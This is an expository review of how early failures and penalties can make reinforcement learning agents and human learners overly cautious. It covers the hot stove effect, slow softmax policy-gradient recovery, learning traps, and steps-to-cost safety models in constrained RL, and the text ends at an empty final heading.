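# How early training failures can lock learning agents into excessive caution

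## Penalties, exploration and the question of recovery

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has scored well. In Island Navigation, a small test world, the agent moves around a grid that represents an island. It earns a positive score only by reaching a goal cell, and if it steps into the water it receives a large negative score and the attempt ends. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a standard agent on four versions of this island. The agent explored at first, ran into the water, and soon settled into moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. This kept it out of the water, but it did not reliably reach the goal, and its attempts ran to the limit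 of 100 steps.

Mani and colleagues attribute the agent's caution to the timing of its failures. In their account, heavy penalties early in training make the agent overestimate danger everywhere. It then explores less, so it gets too little new experience to correct the estimate. The general claim is that an agent that fails badly early in training can stay too cautious permanently, even where bolder behaviour would have earned more reward. This is plausible but much harder to establish than the behaviour itself, because an agent that stands still may have drawn a false conclusion from its first failures, or it may have correctly found that standing still is the best policy under the rewards its designers wrote.

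### How an agent gets its evidence

The basic vocabulary is small. At each step the agent is in some state (its cell on the island, say), picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. Its policy, π, is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and in most current work that rule is a neural network. The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

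G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Many agents also keep a value estimate, Q(s, a), of the return expected after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

Q-learning, a common first algorithm for students, corrects that estimate after every step. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a browser tool that displays the correction with the actual numbers filled in:

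Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. In Jueng's default grid, walking into a pit subtracts 10 points and ends the attempt, each ordinary step subtracts 0.1, and α = 0.3. If an agent's estimates all start at zero, walking into a pit lowers its estimate for that move to −3, while an ordinary step lowers an estimate by only 0.03. From then on, whenever the agent chooses by its estimates, it will avoid the move into the pit.

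The update changes only the entry for the state and action the agent has just tried. This does no harm in Jueng's grid, because the pits never change. But if the bad result was a fluke, or the goal lay just beyond the place where the agent failed, the estimate will be too low. It can rise only if the agent makes the move again, but the agent avoids the move because the estimate is low, and so never corrects the error. This bias is called the hot stove effect.

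Supervised learning has no such loop. Bista (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that an image classifier works through the same labelled pictures whatever it guesses, whereas a reinforcement learner's actions influence the data it will see later. The usual safeguard is to make the agent explore, for instance by having it act at random some fixed share of the time. This was enough on Jueng's grid, where agents that acted at random 5%, 30% or 100% of the time all reached the best possible return within 600 attempts, despite the pits. Early punishment therefore does not trap every learner, but these agents faced a grid of just 25 cells, had a separate table entry for every move and regularly acted at random. A large neural network has no separate entries, and its designers may not be able to let it act at random very often.

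### Fines and limits

Designers can discourage failure by putting a penalty into the reward, or by counting failures separately and setting a limit on them. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designers fix the fine at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. If the fine is too large, the most profitable policy is to leave the car in the garage. Designers can instead choose an acceptable collision rate at the start and adjust the fine during training until the agent meets that rate.

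Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making this second approach the main formalism for safe exploration. It goes by the name of constrained or safe reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost, and the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of the policy, J_C(π) is the expected total of its costs over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), and d is the cost limit. In a simulated driving task, Mani and colleagues set d = 1, with each collision adding to the cost. The limit applies to an average, and an agent that begins with no knowledge of the task will probably break it many times while learning. Early violations are thus an ordinary part of training, even when the finished policy is safe.

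A separate limit on cost makes it possible to say when an agent is too careful. Bista sets students an exercise with two policies, one returning 90 at a cost of 12 and the other returning 70 at a cost of 5, under a limit of 8. Only the second policy is permissible, so an agent that settles on it has not been too careful. If there were a third policy that returned 80 at a cost of 7, the same agent would be over-conservative, because its policy would avoid actions that could raise its return within the permitted level of risk. When the penalty is part of the reward, there is no limit to check against, so the agent's total, including penalties, has to be compared with the best total that any policy could reach.

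### What lock-in requires

Over-caution often occurs with exploration collapse, in which an agent tries a narrower range of actions or states and stops gathering evidence about the rest. But the two are distinct, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, describe a collapse that involved no punishment. A language-model agent went through a maze of 25 rooms 20 times, writing reflections on each attempt to guide the next. It found a route to a reward of 40, repeated it, and never discovered the room worth 80, which a version without memory occasionally reached.

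Penalties can also widen exploration. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents that started from the same language model and had to find objects in a text environment. Their training differed only in that one agent faced a small added penalty, weighted at one-fortieth of the reward for success. That agent explored more broadly, and after the first 50 training steps it began to succeed more often. It also made far fewer repeated attempts at actions the environment did not allow. Such repeats reveal nothing new, so the agent lost no information by avoiding them. It is riskier to penalize the moves an agent has to make to find out where the reward is.

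Lock-in is a stronger claim than over-caution or collapse. It means that early experience made an agent overly cautious, and that further training under the same conditions does not undo this caution or undoes it only very slowly. To demonstrate lock-in, researchers must show that a better policy exists within the permitted risk. They must also show that early experience caused the avoidance, by comparing the agent with others that had different early training but otherwise the same task. Finally, they must show that the caution persists through more training, because a short experiment cannot distinguish slow learning from lock-in.

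Watching an agent is not enough to tell whether a better policy exists. Jueng demonstrates this by replacing the pit's penalty with a bonus. The trained agents headed for a pit in all ten runs with a bonus of 5, and in all ten with a bonus of 20. The grid is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. With a bonus of 5, going to a pit is worth about 4.0 from the start and going to the goal is worth 6.38, so the agents had learned the worse option. The pit was closer, falling in ended the attempt, and they seldom reached the goal. The pit becomes the best destination at a bonus of about 7.8, and with a bonus of 20 it is worth 16.86. Jueng admits to having first misread the result at 5 as agents exploiting a badly written reward. Although this experiment uses a bonus rather than a penalty, the same check applies to an agent that stands still. Researchers can calculate the best policy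 or, if the task is too big for that, look for any permitted policy that does better.

### Four possible causes

Where caution does persist, any of four things may be responsible.

1. The data: the agent no longer visits the states or tries the actions it rates as bad, so nothing arrives to correct the rating.
2. The network: new evidence arrives but the network cannot fit it, because it has overfitted its early data (primacy bias) or lost some of its ability to learn (plasticity loss).
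3. The gradient: the bold action has become so rare that the updates which would make it more likely shrink almost to nothing.
4. The objective: inaction really is the best policy under the reward or the limit, and so there is no lock-in.

The distinction affects which repair will work. More exploration does little if the network cannot learn from what the agent finds, and if the objective is at fault, the designers have to rewrite it. The gradient problem is the least intuitive of the four. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives it for models that can decline to answer. In the standard kind of policy, the average push that training gives an action is proportional to its probability. For the same advantage in reward, an action with a probability of one in a thousand gets about a thousandth of the push it would get if it were nearly certain.

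One experiment illustrates how a penalty can keep agents from gathering the data they need. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes agents that had to cross a grid along an invisible path, which changed with every attempt. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start of the same path, where it could use its memory to get further. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Without any penalty, agents with five kinds of memory network succeeded in 14% to 20% of test attempts. When the researchers added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, success fell to zero for every network. The agents stopped stepping off the path and spent all 128 steps of each attempt on cells that carried no penalty.

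The training logs suggest that the problem lay in the data the agents collected. In the runs whose first success the researchers tracked, the penalised agents did not reach the goal once in 20 million steps, so their data contained no evidence of its value that a network could have fitted badly. Their actions stayed highly random throughout, but only within the safe cells, so variety in actions can conceal a collapse in the variety of states visited. When the researchers added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, the first success came within 10,000 steps. The two strongest networks recovered to roughly the level they reached with the same bonus and no penalty. One of the two bonuses the researchers tried was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty per step, so it can hardly have worked by outweighing the penalty.

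Whether this is lock-in is less clear. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. This overstates how avoidable they are, since no agent can know a hidden path in advance, but a better policy did exist. One of the rescued networks fell about seven times per attempt, for a total penalty of about 0.055, and reached the goal 63% of the time, while the cautious agents earned nothing. The caution also persisted through a long training run. However, the penalty applied throughout training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the first penalties from the effect of continually penalizing exploration. One way to separate them would be to lift the penalty once the agents had stopped falling and see whether they began to explore again.

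A matched penalty had no such effect in a second task, where the agent had to remember an object and pick its match at a distant junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a place to rest without penalty, though their appendix describes an action in that task that carries none. Perhaps a likelier reason is that a blind guess at the junction is right half the time. Those agents kept getting the reward whether or not they had learned anything about the object, so they always had some evidence that moving was worth the penalty.

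## A learner choosing between a safe and a risky option

The hot stove effect can arise in a learner with only two options, one with a fixed payoff and one whose payoff varies. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to explain why people and organisations often seem averse to risk or novelty, and argued that this caution need not reflect a preference for safety. A learner that repeats what has worked stops trying an option it underestimates, so it does not correct the error as it would with an option it overestimates and keeps trying. The name comes from a remark by Mark Twain, which Fujikawa (2009) retells in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

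### Giving up on the better option

Suppose the safe option always gives a reward of 0. The risky option gives +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, so its average reward is 0.4 per try. The learner is not given these odds. It tracks the total reward from the risky option and keeps choosing that option while the total is at least 0. Once the total is negative, it takes the safe option forever. This crude rule amounts to choosing whichever option has the better average so far.

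To find out how many learners quit, let h be the probability that the total ever falls one step (2 points) below its present level. Either the next try loses, or it wins and the total must then fall two steps, each with probability h:

h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The smaller one applies because the total drifts upwards on average. So about 67% of learners permanently abandon the better option. This calculation is an example of the gambler's ruin problem.

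Most of the quitting happens very early. After the first try, 40% of learners quit, and nearly 10% more quit after the third. Everyone who quits leaves with a negative average and never revises it, while the averages of the one-third who stay settle near the true 0.4. All the learners faced the same odds and applied the same rule correctly, and they differed only in the order in which their wins and losses arrived.

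One remedy is to start the learner with an optimistic estimate. If it begins as though it had already won three times, its total starts at 6 and has to fall four steps before it quits. The probability of that is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. The drawback is that an optimistic learner takes longer to abandon a bad option. If the risky option lost 60% of the time, both learners would always quit eventually, but the ordinary learner would lose 2 points and take five tries on average, while the optimistic one would lose 8 points and take 20.

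### When the loss arrives

The timing of a failure matters most when failures are rare and large. Suppose the risky option now pays +2 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.9. Under the same rule, a learner whose first loss comes on its tenth try drops from 18 points to −2 and quits. If the first loss comes one try later, the total falls from 20 to 0 and the learner continues. The chance of a loss within the first ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, so about 40% of learners quit this way.

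A first loss on the twentieth try cuts the total from 38 to 18, and the learner continues, though with less margin it has about a 25% chance of quitting later. A learner that took the same loss on its first try has no chance of returning. Over an unlimited run about 53% of learners quit, roughly three quarters of them because of a first loss in the first ten tries. Three imagined wins help much less here, reducing the share who quit from 53% to 45%, because they add only 6 points against a loss of 20.

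The 60% of learners who get through ten tries without a loss also misjudge the option. Because they have seen only wins, they rate it at 2, more than twice its true value. This error does no lasting harm because they keep playing and eventually experience losses. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell develops a formal theory of the effect and concludes that options with rare bad outcomes can even produce risk-seeking. When the payoff is symmetric, the bias is towards safety. This bias can appear even when the learner follows an optimal policy, because the expected loss from another try may still exceed the value of the information.

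### Forced tries and free information

The learner stays stuck only because it stops trying the risky option. Suppose a learner that has quit the 60/40 option must still take it on one round in ten, whatever its total. It is then certain to recover, but this may take a long time if it explores rarely. From a total of −2, it needs one step up to reach 0, which takes five tries on average, or 50 rounds. With one forced try in a hundred rounds, it takes 500 rounds. In the second example, a learner that loses 20 on its first try needs about 22 tries to get back to 0, or about 220 rounds at the 10% rate.

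Forced exploration also keeps losing points if the risky option is the worse one. With the 60/40 odds reversed, trying it on a tenth of all rounds would lose 0.04 points per round on average, indefinitely, whereas a learner that abandons it for good loses 2 points and then nothing more. Denrell and March argue more generally that slower or less precise adaptation protects good options from hasty rejection but also makes the learner more likely to persist with bad ones.

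Feedback on the rejected option avoids this trade-off. If a learner that chooses the safe option still sees what the risky one would have returned, its total changes every round and climbs from −2 back to 0 in five rounds on average, without the learner incurring any losses.

### Sampling less without stopping

Real learners rarely avoid an option completely. Someone looking for their preferred kind of berry may still come across the other kind. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias persists even when a poor first impression only makes the second sample smaller.

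In his example, payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it isn't, and averages them all. Ten more draws shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6 in expectation, while one more draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3. High and low starts are equally likely, but low ones are diluted less, so the expected final average is −0.141 and about 59% of learners end below zero.

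The general proof is short. Let u be the option's true mean, k the size of the first sample, x̄₁ its average and n the size of the second sample, which depends on x̄₁. The expected final average is then

E[x̄₂] = u + k · Cov(x̄₁, 1/(k + n))

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. If good first results lead to larger second samples, 1/(k + n) falls as x̄₁ rises, and the learner underestimates the option on average. A learner that investigated its disappointments more thoroughly than its successes would have the opposite bias. None of this depends on the shape of the payoff distribution.

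A Bayesian learner, which gives more weight to larger samples, partly avoids this excessive caution. Denrell shows that the average belief across many such learners equals the average value of the options they drew, since a rational learner cannot expect its next sample to move its belief in a known direction. Even so, most of the learners end up below that average. When the options' means and the noise in their payoffs both had a variance of 1, 53.4% of learners finished with a negative belief about an option that had a 50% chance of being bad. With a noise variance of 5, the figure was 57.7%. The average still balances because the optimists, though fewer, have more data and hold stronger beliefs than the pessimists. Most learners can therefore be overcautious even if all of them update their beliefs correctly.

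Denrell's bias in simple averages fades as the samples grow. It need not fade in a learner that keeps giving fixed weight to its latest result, as Q-learning does when α is constant. Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, study a learner of this type. Its safe option pays 1, and its risky option pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. It chooses by a softmax rule, which turns estimates into probabilities:

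P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q − 1)))

Here Q is the learner's estimate of the risky option's value, and a larger β makes the learner follow its estimates more strictly. In the long run, this learner prefers the worse option whenever α(β + 1) is greater than 2, a result Toyokawa and colleagues take from Denrell's 2007 theory.

The threshold follows from how long the learner waits between risky tries. Immediately after each risky try, its estimates are spread evenly around the correct value of 1.5, with variance α/(2 − α). But the average wait until the next risky try is 1/P(risky), which is short after a high estimate and can be very long after a low one. Averaging the waits over all the estimates gives the number of safe choices for each risky one:

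exp(−β/2 + αβ² / (2(2 − α)))

This is greater than 1 exactly when α(β + 1) is greater than 2. With β = 7 and α = 0.5, the learner takes the better option less than 1% of the time. If α drops to 0.1, one bad result moves the estimate less, and the learner takes the better option about 90% of the time. The learner with α = 0.5 continues to prefer the safe option even though it never quits and never runs out of new evidence.

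### Why a softmax policy recovers slowly

Many current agents adjust their policy directly instead of choosing by estimates of value. In the simplest case the agent has a score for each option, the logit, and a softmax rule converts the scores into probabilities. Let p be the probability of the risky option, Y the payoff received and η the step size. Policy gradient, the standard way of training such a policy, changes the risky option's logit by η(1 − p)Y after a risky choice and by −ηpY after a safe one. Risky choices happen with probability p and safe ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change per round is

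η p(1 − p) × (mean risky payoff − mean safe payoff)

*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) derives the version for any number of options. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1%. If early losses have reduced an agent's probability of choosing the risky option to 1%, it therefore learns about that option roughly 25 times more slowly than an agent that chooses it half the time, even though the option is no worse than before.

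In the 60/40 example, with η = 0.01 and every step equal to its average, an agent needs about 1,700 rounds to raise its probability of choosing the risky option from 10% back to 50%. It needs about 13,500 rounds if it starts from 1%, and about 127,000 from 0.1%. Language-model trainers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the penalty's effect on a rare action also weakens as the action's probability falls.

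*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two training runs with three options. Both began with 94% of the probability on a poor option. When the best option had 5% and the remaining one 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two figures swapped, the policy first moved towards the wrong option and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. The updates involved no randomness, so the slowness came entirely from the gradient.

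Even so, the agent is not locked in permanently. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in problems of this kind, with a single state and a fixed set of options, policy gradient converges to the best policy with probability 1 at any constant step size. The result gives little information about how long recovery takes. Lattimore shows that an agent starting from equal probabilities avoids the problem if its step size is small enough. With high probability, the best option's logit then never falls more than 1 below that of any worse option. The safe step size shrinks with the square of the smallest gap between the best option and a worse one, so the agent must learn most slowly when the options are hardest to tell apart. Lattimore also cites a case where an agent with a larger step size loses roughly the full gap every round, even over a long run.

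The problem is worse when there are many states. The gradient formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) multiplies an action's probability by how often the agent visits the state where the action is available, so both factors shrink the gradient for a rare action in a rarely visited state. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which the best action in a later state keeps losing probability until the agent has learned what to do in earlier ones, and by then its probability is so low that it takes a long time to recover.

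Forced exploration helps this agent less than it helps one that chooses by estimated value. Random tries provide data about the risky option, but the usual correction weights each try by how likely the policy itself was to make it, which restores the factor p in the average update. Corrected tries give the agent steadier evidence without making its average step larger. If designers drop the correction, the agent no longer follows the gradient of its own expected reward.

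### Experiments with people

Experiments with people give mixed support for the two-option effect. Fujikawa had 42 students choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times in each of three problems. In one problem, one button always gave 3 points and the other gave 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. People who rely on small samples will often see no zeros and prefer the risky button, while the hot stove effect should drive them to the safe one. The students chose the risky button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev with the same payoffs. Fujikawa concluded that the hot stove effect matters about as much as reliance on small samples.

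The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the 15-point difference is between different groups in two different experiments, and Fujikawa had no group that saw the payoffs of the button they rejected. The individual results are more suggestive than the average. Three students pressed the risky button exactly once in 400 rounds, as we would expect if a single bad result had put them off, while five pressed it more than 90% of the time. But two never pressed it, so a bad experience with it cannot explain their caution.

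Other experiments did not find the effect. Biele, Erev and Ert report in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* that their typical participant did not learn to avoid risk when payoffs changed over time. People may have kept returning to the risky option because they had reason to expect payoffs to change. Another possible explanation comes from the learning model. When Toyokawa and colleagues fitted it to 585 people, those with a higher α(β + 1) avoided good risks more, as the theory predicts. But the median for people working alone was 0.3, far below the threshold of 2 in the model's basic task. Most people in these experiments revised their estimates too slowly for a bad result to lock them into avoiding the risky option.

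The effect is stronger when people generalise from one option to others. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, had 101 people play a beekeeper who could harvest from a hive or avoid it. The bees differed in four features, and only the quarter with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. Harvesting from a friendly hive paid 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10. The task was hard partly because players had to notice that both features mattered. A player who blamed only one would also avoid a type of friendly bee and never find out that it was friendly.

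One group learned about a hive only by harvesting from it, while the other was also told about the hives it avoided. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the second, and followed a one-feature rule more closely. The groups did not differ significantly in points, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested from almost every hive. In a computer simulation of the task, Rich and Gureckis gave one learner the same amount of feedback as the trapped learner but spread it over the hives at random. This learner developed no bias, so the trapped learner's bias came from which hives it got feedback on rather than from a shortage of feedback.

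In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of timing directly. They used a similar task, with gains of 1 point and losses of 3, and about 75 people in each group. Two groups first saw the same 24 bees in different orders, then completed 72 more trials of ordinary learning. One group met dangerous bees before seeing every type of safe bee, while the other saw all the safe types first.

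| Order of the first 24 bees | Trapped, feedback only after approaching | Trapped, full feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous bees before one safe type | 42.7% | 8.0% |
| All safe types first | 28.9% | 3.7% |
| Random | 21.3% | 5.3% |

People counted as trapped if they used a one-feature rule in the final test. Early losses in the wrong place doubled the number of trapped people compared with a random order, and the excess remained 72 trials later. This is close to the test that a claim of lock-in needs, in which everyone does the same task and only the early experience differs. However, the order that Liu and colleagues designed to protect people did no better than a random one. With full feedback, few people were trapped, whatever the order.

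It is hard to get people out of this trap. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found that people fell into it despite several changes to the task that should have helped. FORRT's register of replication attempts lists a successful repeat of their first experiment in 2023. In five experiments reported in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), most trapped learners stayed trapped even after watching a partner use the correct rule. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* reports that young children do better than adults in a task of this kind. They try more of the options that might hurt them and learn more accurately which ones do.

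## A grid world and a robot hand where agents stop trying

The two-option learner underrated only the option that had gone badly. In a neural network, a failure in one place can also lower the estimates for places where nothing bad has happened. Mani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that early penalties can make a neural network agent too cautious. Their island agent ended up going back and forth near its starting point.

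### The island, with and without a distance reading

The island agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Its input was an image of the whole grid. It could move left, right, up or down but could not stay in place, so the closest it could come to standing still was moving back and forth. Each attempt used one of the four maps at random, and the maps differed in their start cells, goal cells and water. With a single map, the agent could have memorised a sequence of moves without learning anything about water.

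Mani and colleagues also trained a DQN with one extra input, the number of moves from the agent's cell to the nearest water. The maps, the reward and the penalty stayed the same. This agent learned low values for cells next to the water and high values for those three moves away. It explored more of the island and ended with the best policy. The agent without this input had low values for every cell, so its estimates gave it no reason to leave the area around the start.

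The distance reading added no information, because the distance can be worked out from the positions of the agent and the water in the image. Any route available to the second agent was therefore available to the first, for the same reward, so the objective could not have caused the first agent's caution. The gradient problem does not apply either, because a DQN chooses actions by their estimated value and has no action probabilities that could shrink. The remaining possible causes are the data and the network.

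Both probably contributed. After a fall into the water, the network has to link the penalty to some feature of the image. If it links the penalty to features that most cells share, the estimates fall everywhere, and the agent explores too little to correct them. The distance reading was a single feature that fitted the penalty well. Rich and Gureckis's beekeepers made a similar mistake when they avoided friendly bees that shared one feature with the dangerous ones.

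The flat estimates are weaker evidence of exaggerated danger than they appear. Only the goal gives a reward on this island, so an agent that never reaches it should estimate values near zero for all dry moves, even if it judges the water correctly. Estimates near zero might therefore only mean that the agent's data contained too few visits to the goal. Stronger evidence of exaggerated danger would be estimates well below zero in cells far from the water.

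The experiment also did not vary early experience. The two agents differed in their inputs, and a distance reading would help even an agent that was merely slow to learn from images. Testing the role of early penalties would have required another agent with the same inputs but a penalty that was milder or began only after it had found the goal. The researchers did try resetting the network during training, but this caused many more failures and improved performance little.

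### A robot hand under tighter limits

The second demonstration uses AdroitHandPen, a simulated task in which a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen from one random orientation to another. The policy receives the joint angles, the palm's pose, and the pen's current and target poses, and it sets the joint angles. The hand earns more reward the closer the pen is to its target. Dropping the pen incurs a cost of 1, and the hand cannot pick it up again, so the total cost of an episode is at most 1. The cost limit is therefore roughly the share of episodes in which the hand may drop the pen. A limit of 0.1 allows one drop in ten episodes, and 0.01 allows one in a hundred.

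Mani and colleagues trained the hand with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, each meant to raise the reward while keeping the expected cost within the limit. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often and became more conservative. With a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and did not move. They attribute this stillness to the hand's early drops, and they consider a lower limit essentially equivalent to a heavier penalty.

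However, keeping the hand still may have been the best policy the limit allowed. It is over-conservative only if some policy can turn the pen while dropping it in fewer than one episode in a hundred, and the experiment did not show that one exists. Researchers could check by counting how often the hands trained under looser limits still drop the pen at the end of training.

The researchers set the limit to 0.1 in their main experiments on the hand because agents with a limit of 0 learned nothing. The results for their remedy therefore mostly concern a milder problem than the motionless hand. They also compared plain CPO with the remedied version over a range of limits, and the remedied version achieved a better balance between final return and drops during training. This suggests that plain CPO was missing better policies, but it doesn't show whether any of them would satisfy the strictest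 limit.

### Counting the steps to a failure

Few tasks come with a measure of distance to danger, so a second network learns one. This network, the steps-to-cost model, is trained alongside the policy and predicts how soon the agent is likely to fail from its current state.

1. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of actions the agent took between that state and the failure. If the hand drops the pen at step 30, the state at step 29 gets the label 1 and the state at step 10 gets the label 20. If there was no failure, every state gets the maximum label, H, which was 40 steps for the hand.
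2. The program groups the labels into bins of four steps, so a maximum of 40 leaves ten possible answers.
3. The model takes a state s and outputs a probability for each bin. Training lowers the loss

   L = −log S_δ(s)

   where S_δ(s) is the probability the model gave to the correct bin. A model that gives the correct bin 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.1.
4. The program appends all the model's probabilities to the state, and the policy chooses its action from this longer input, {s, S(s)}. If the input is a camera image, the probabilities join the features that a network has extracted from it.

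The reward, the cost and the cost limit do not change, and the program does not block any action. The policy just has an extra input, much like the distance reading on the island. One weakness is that the model covers only the next H steps, so it would rate the agent as safe at the entrance to a long one-way track that ends in a failure.

The model is trained on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that here includes episodes from earlier versions of the policy. The model helped less when Mani and colleagues trained it only on the current policy's episodes. A single number for the current policy's risk of failure did not help at all, which they attribute to CPO already estimating this risk. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from past experience of places the policy no longer visits, as one would expect if the cautious agents lacked data.

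### Better scores and fewer failures

Mani and colleagues added the model to four algorithms and tested them on the hand, a driving simulator called SafeMetaDrive and two navigation tasks. Each figure below is the average of five training runs, shown with the spread across those runs. CRPO, the other algorithm shown, alternates between raising the reward and reducing the cost.

| Algorithm | Hand: final return | Hand: drops in training | Driving: success rate | Driving: total cost in training |
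|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 6,667 ± 363 | 0.088 ± 0.1 | 2,715 ± 366 |
| CPO with the model | 7,176 ± 1,392 | 4,797 ± 931 | 0.47 ± 0.34 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| CRPO | 7,893 ± 2,576 | 5,752 ± 1,146 | 0.22 ± 0.24 | 2,966 ± 732 |
| CRPO with the model | 8,800 ± 985 | 4,626 ± 447 | 0.53 ± 0.18 | 2,889 ± 549 |

With the model, CPO's return on the hand rose by 73%, and its success rate in driving rose from about 9% to 47%. The five driving runs differed widely, with a spread of 34 percentage points around that 47%. The model raised the average return or success rate for all four algorithms on all four tasks, though one of the gains on the hand was only 7%.

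The failures are harder to reconcile with the diagnosis. An over-cautious agent should fail less often than a bolder one, yet the plain agents had more failures or higher costs than those given the remedy in all 16 comparisons. They may have failed often at first and then stopped trying, which totals for the whole of training would hide. But an agent that often drops the pen and earns little may lack skill, and the model may have helped agents learn the task rather than made them less cautious.

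CPO's low return on the hand may have a lot to do with how the algorithm handles a limit. CRPO without the model earned more on the hand than CPO with it, although CRPO's runs varied a great deal. CRPO faced the same limit and also dropped the pen thousands of times, so if early drops were enough to make a hand over-cautious, it should have had much the same trouble.

Another experiment varied the agent's sensors. If the difficulty lies in recognising danger from raw input, the model should help most when the input is most complex. On a navigation task, the model raised CPO's return from 6.45 to 11.63 with laser range readings, from 3.78 to 9.44 with depth images and from 2.54 to 8.13 with colour images. Mani and colleagues argue from the growing percentage gains that the model matters more with complex input. But the absolute gains are similar, at 5.2, 5.7 and 5.6, so the percentages grow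 mostly because plain CPO does worse with images.

They also trained the model on one navigation task and then gave it, without further training, to a new agent on another task. If agents become too cautious because they misjudge danger early on, a ready-made model should be especially useful. The new agent did learn faster than plain CPO. But an agent that learned its own model from scratch performed better in the end, probably because the hazards in the two tasks differed.

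### The remedy in recorded traffic

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) later tested the remedy independently in a simulator that replayed real traffic recordings from the Waymo and NuPlan datasets. They trained five algorithms with and without the steps-to-cost model, four runs each, and measured how often the car reached its destination in 1,000 scenes it had not trained on.

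| Algorithm | Waymo, plain | Waymo, with the model | NuPlan, plain | NuPlan, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% | 82% | 79% | 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 90% | 72% | 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 67% | 92% | 52% | 71% |
| OnCRPO | 82% | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| P3O | 89% | 93% | 78% | 85% |

The model raised the success rate for four of the five algorithms on Waymo but for only two on NuPlan. CPO, which had improved so much in the original experiments, became more conservative. On Waymo its average cost fell from 2.00 to 1.52, but it reached its destination less often. On NuPlan its cost fell from 3.26 to 1.33 with almost no change in success. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of the differences are statistically significant, but their tests compare scenes rather than training runs, so a significant result does not mean that another four runs would show the same difference.

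Plain CPO also had much less need of a remedy here, succeeding in 88% of Waymo scenes, compared with 9% of attempts in the original driving experiment. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but the difference in scoring could matter for caution. Keswani and Bhattacharyya gave the car 10 points for arriving and subtracted 5 if the episode ended in any other way, including by running out of time far from the goal. Waiting in a safe place until time ran out was therefore penalized, whereas an agent on the island could stay out of the water without any penalty.

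Some safe agents use a safety critic, a network that predicts future cost, and deliberately push its predictions upwards as a precaution. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can flatten the difference between safe and dangerous actions, so the policy gets little guidance. In a navigation task with many hazards, the researchers compared each critic's map of danger with the true one. The error in the map's slopes was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for the pessimistic kind, and 0.10 for their own version, which adds pessimism mainly where the critic is unsure and predicts a high cost.

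The agents' rewards differed much less. In the same task, the agent with the pessimistic critic earned 8.65 and the one with the new critic earned 8.84, a difference well within the spread between results. The gap was wider in a reaching task with a robot arm, where they earned −1.53 and 3.92 respectively. Inaccurate estimates of where danger lies do not always make an agent perform badly. The pessimism in these agents also came from the training rule rather than from early failures.

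### Early penalties or severe ones

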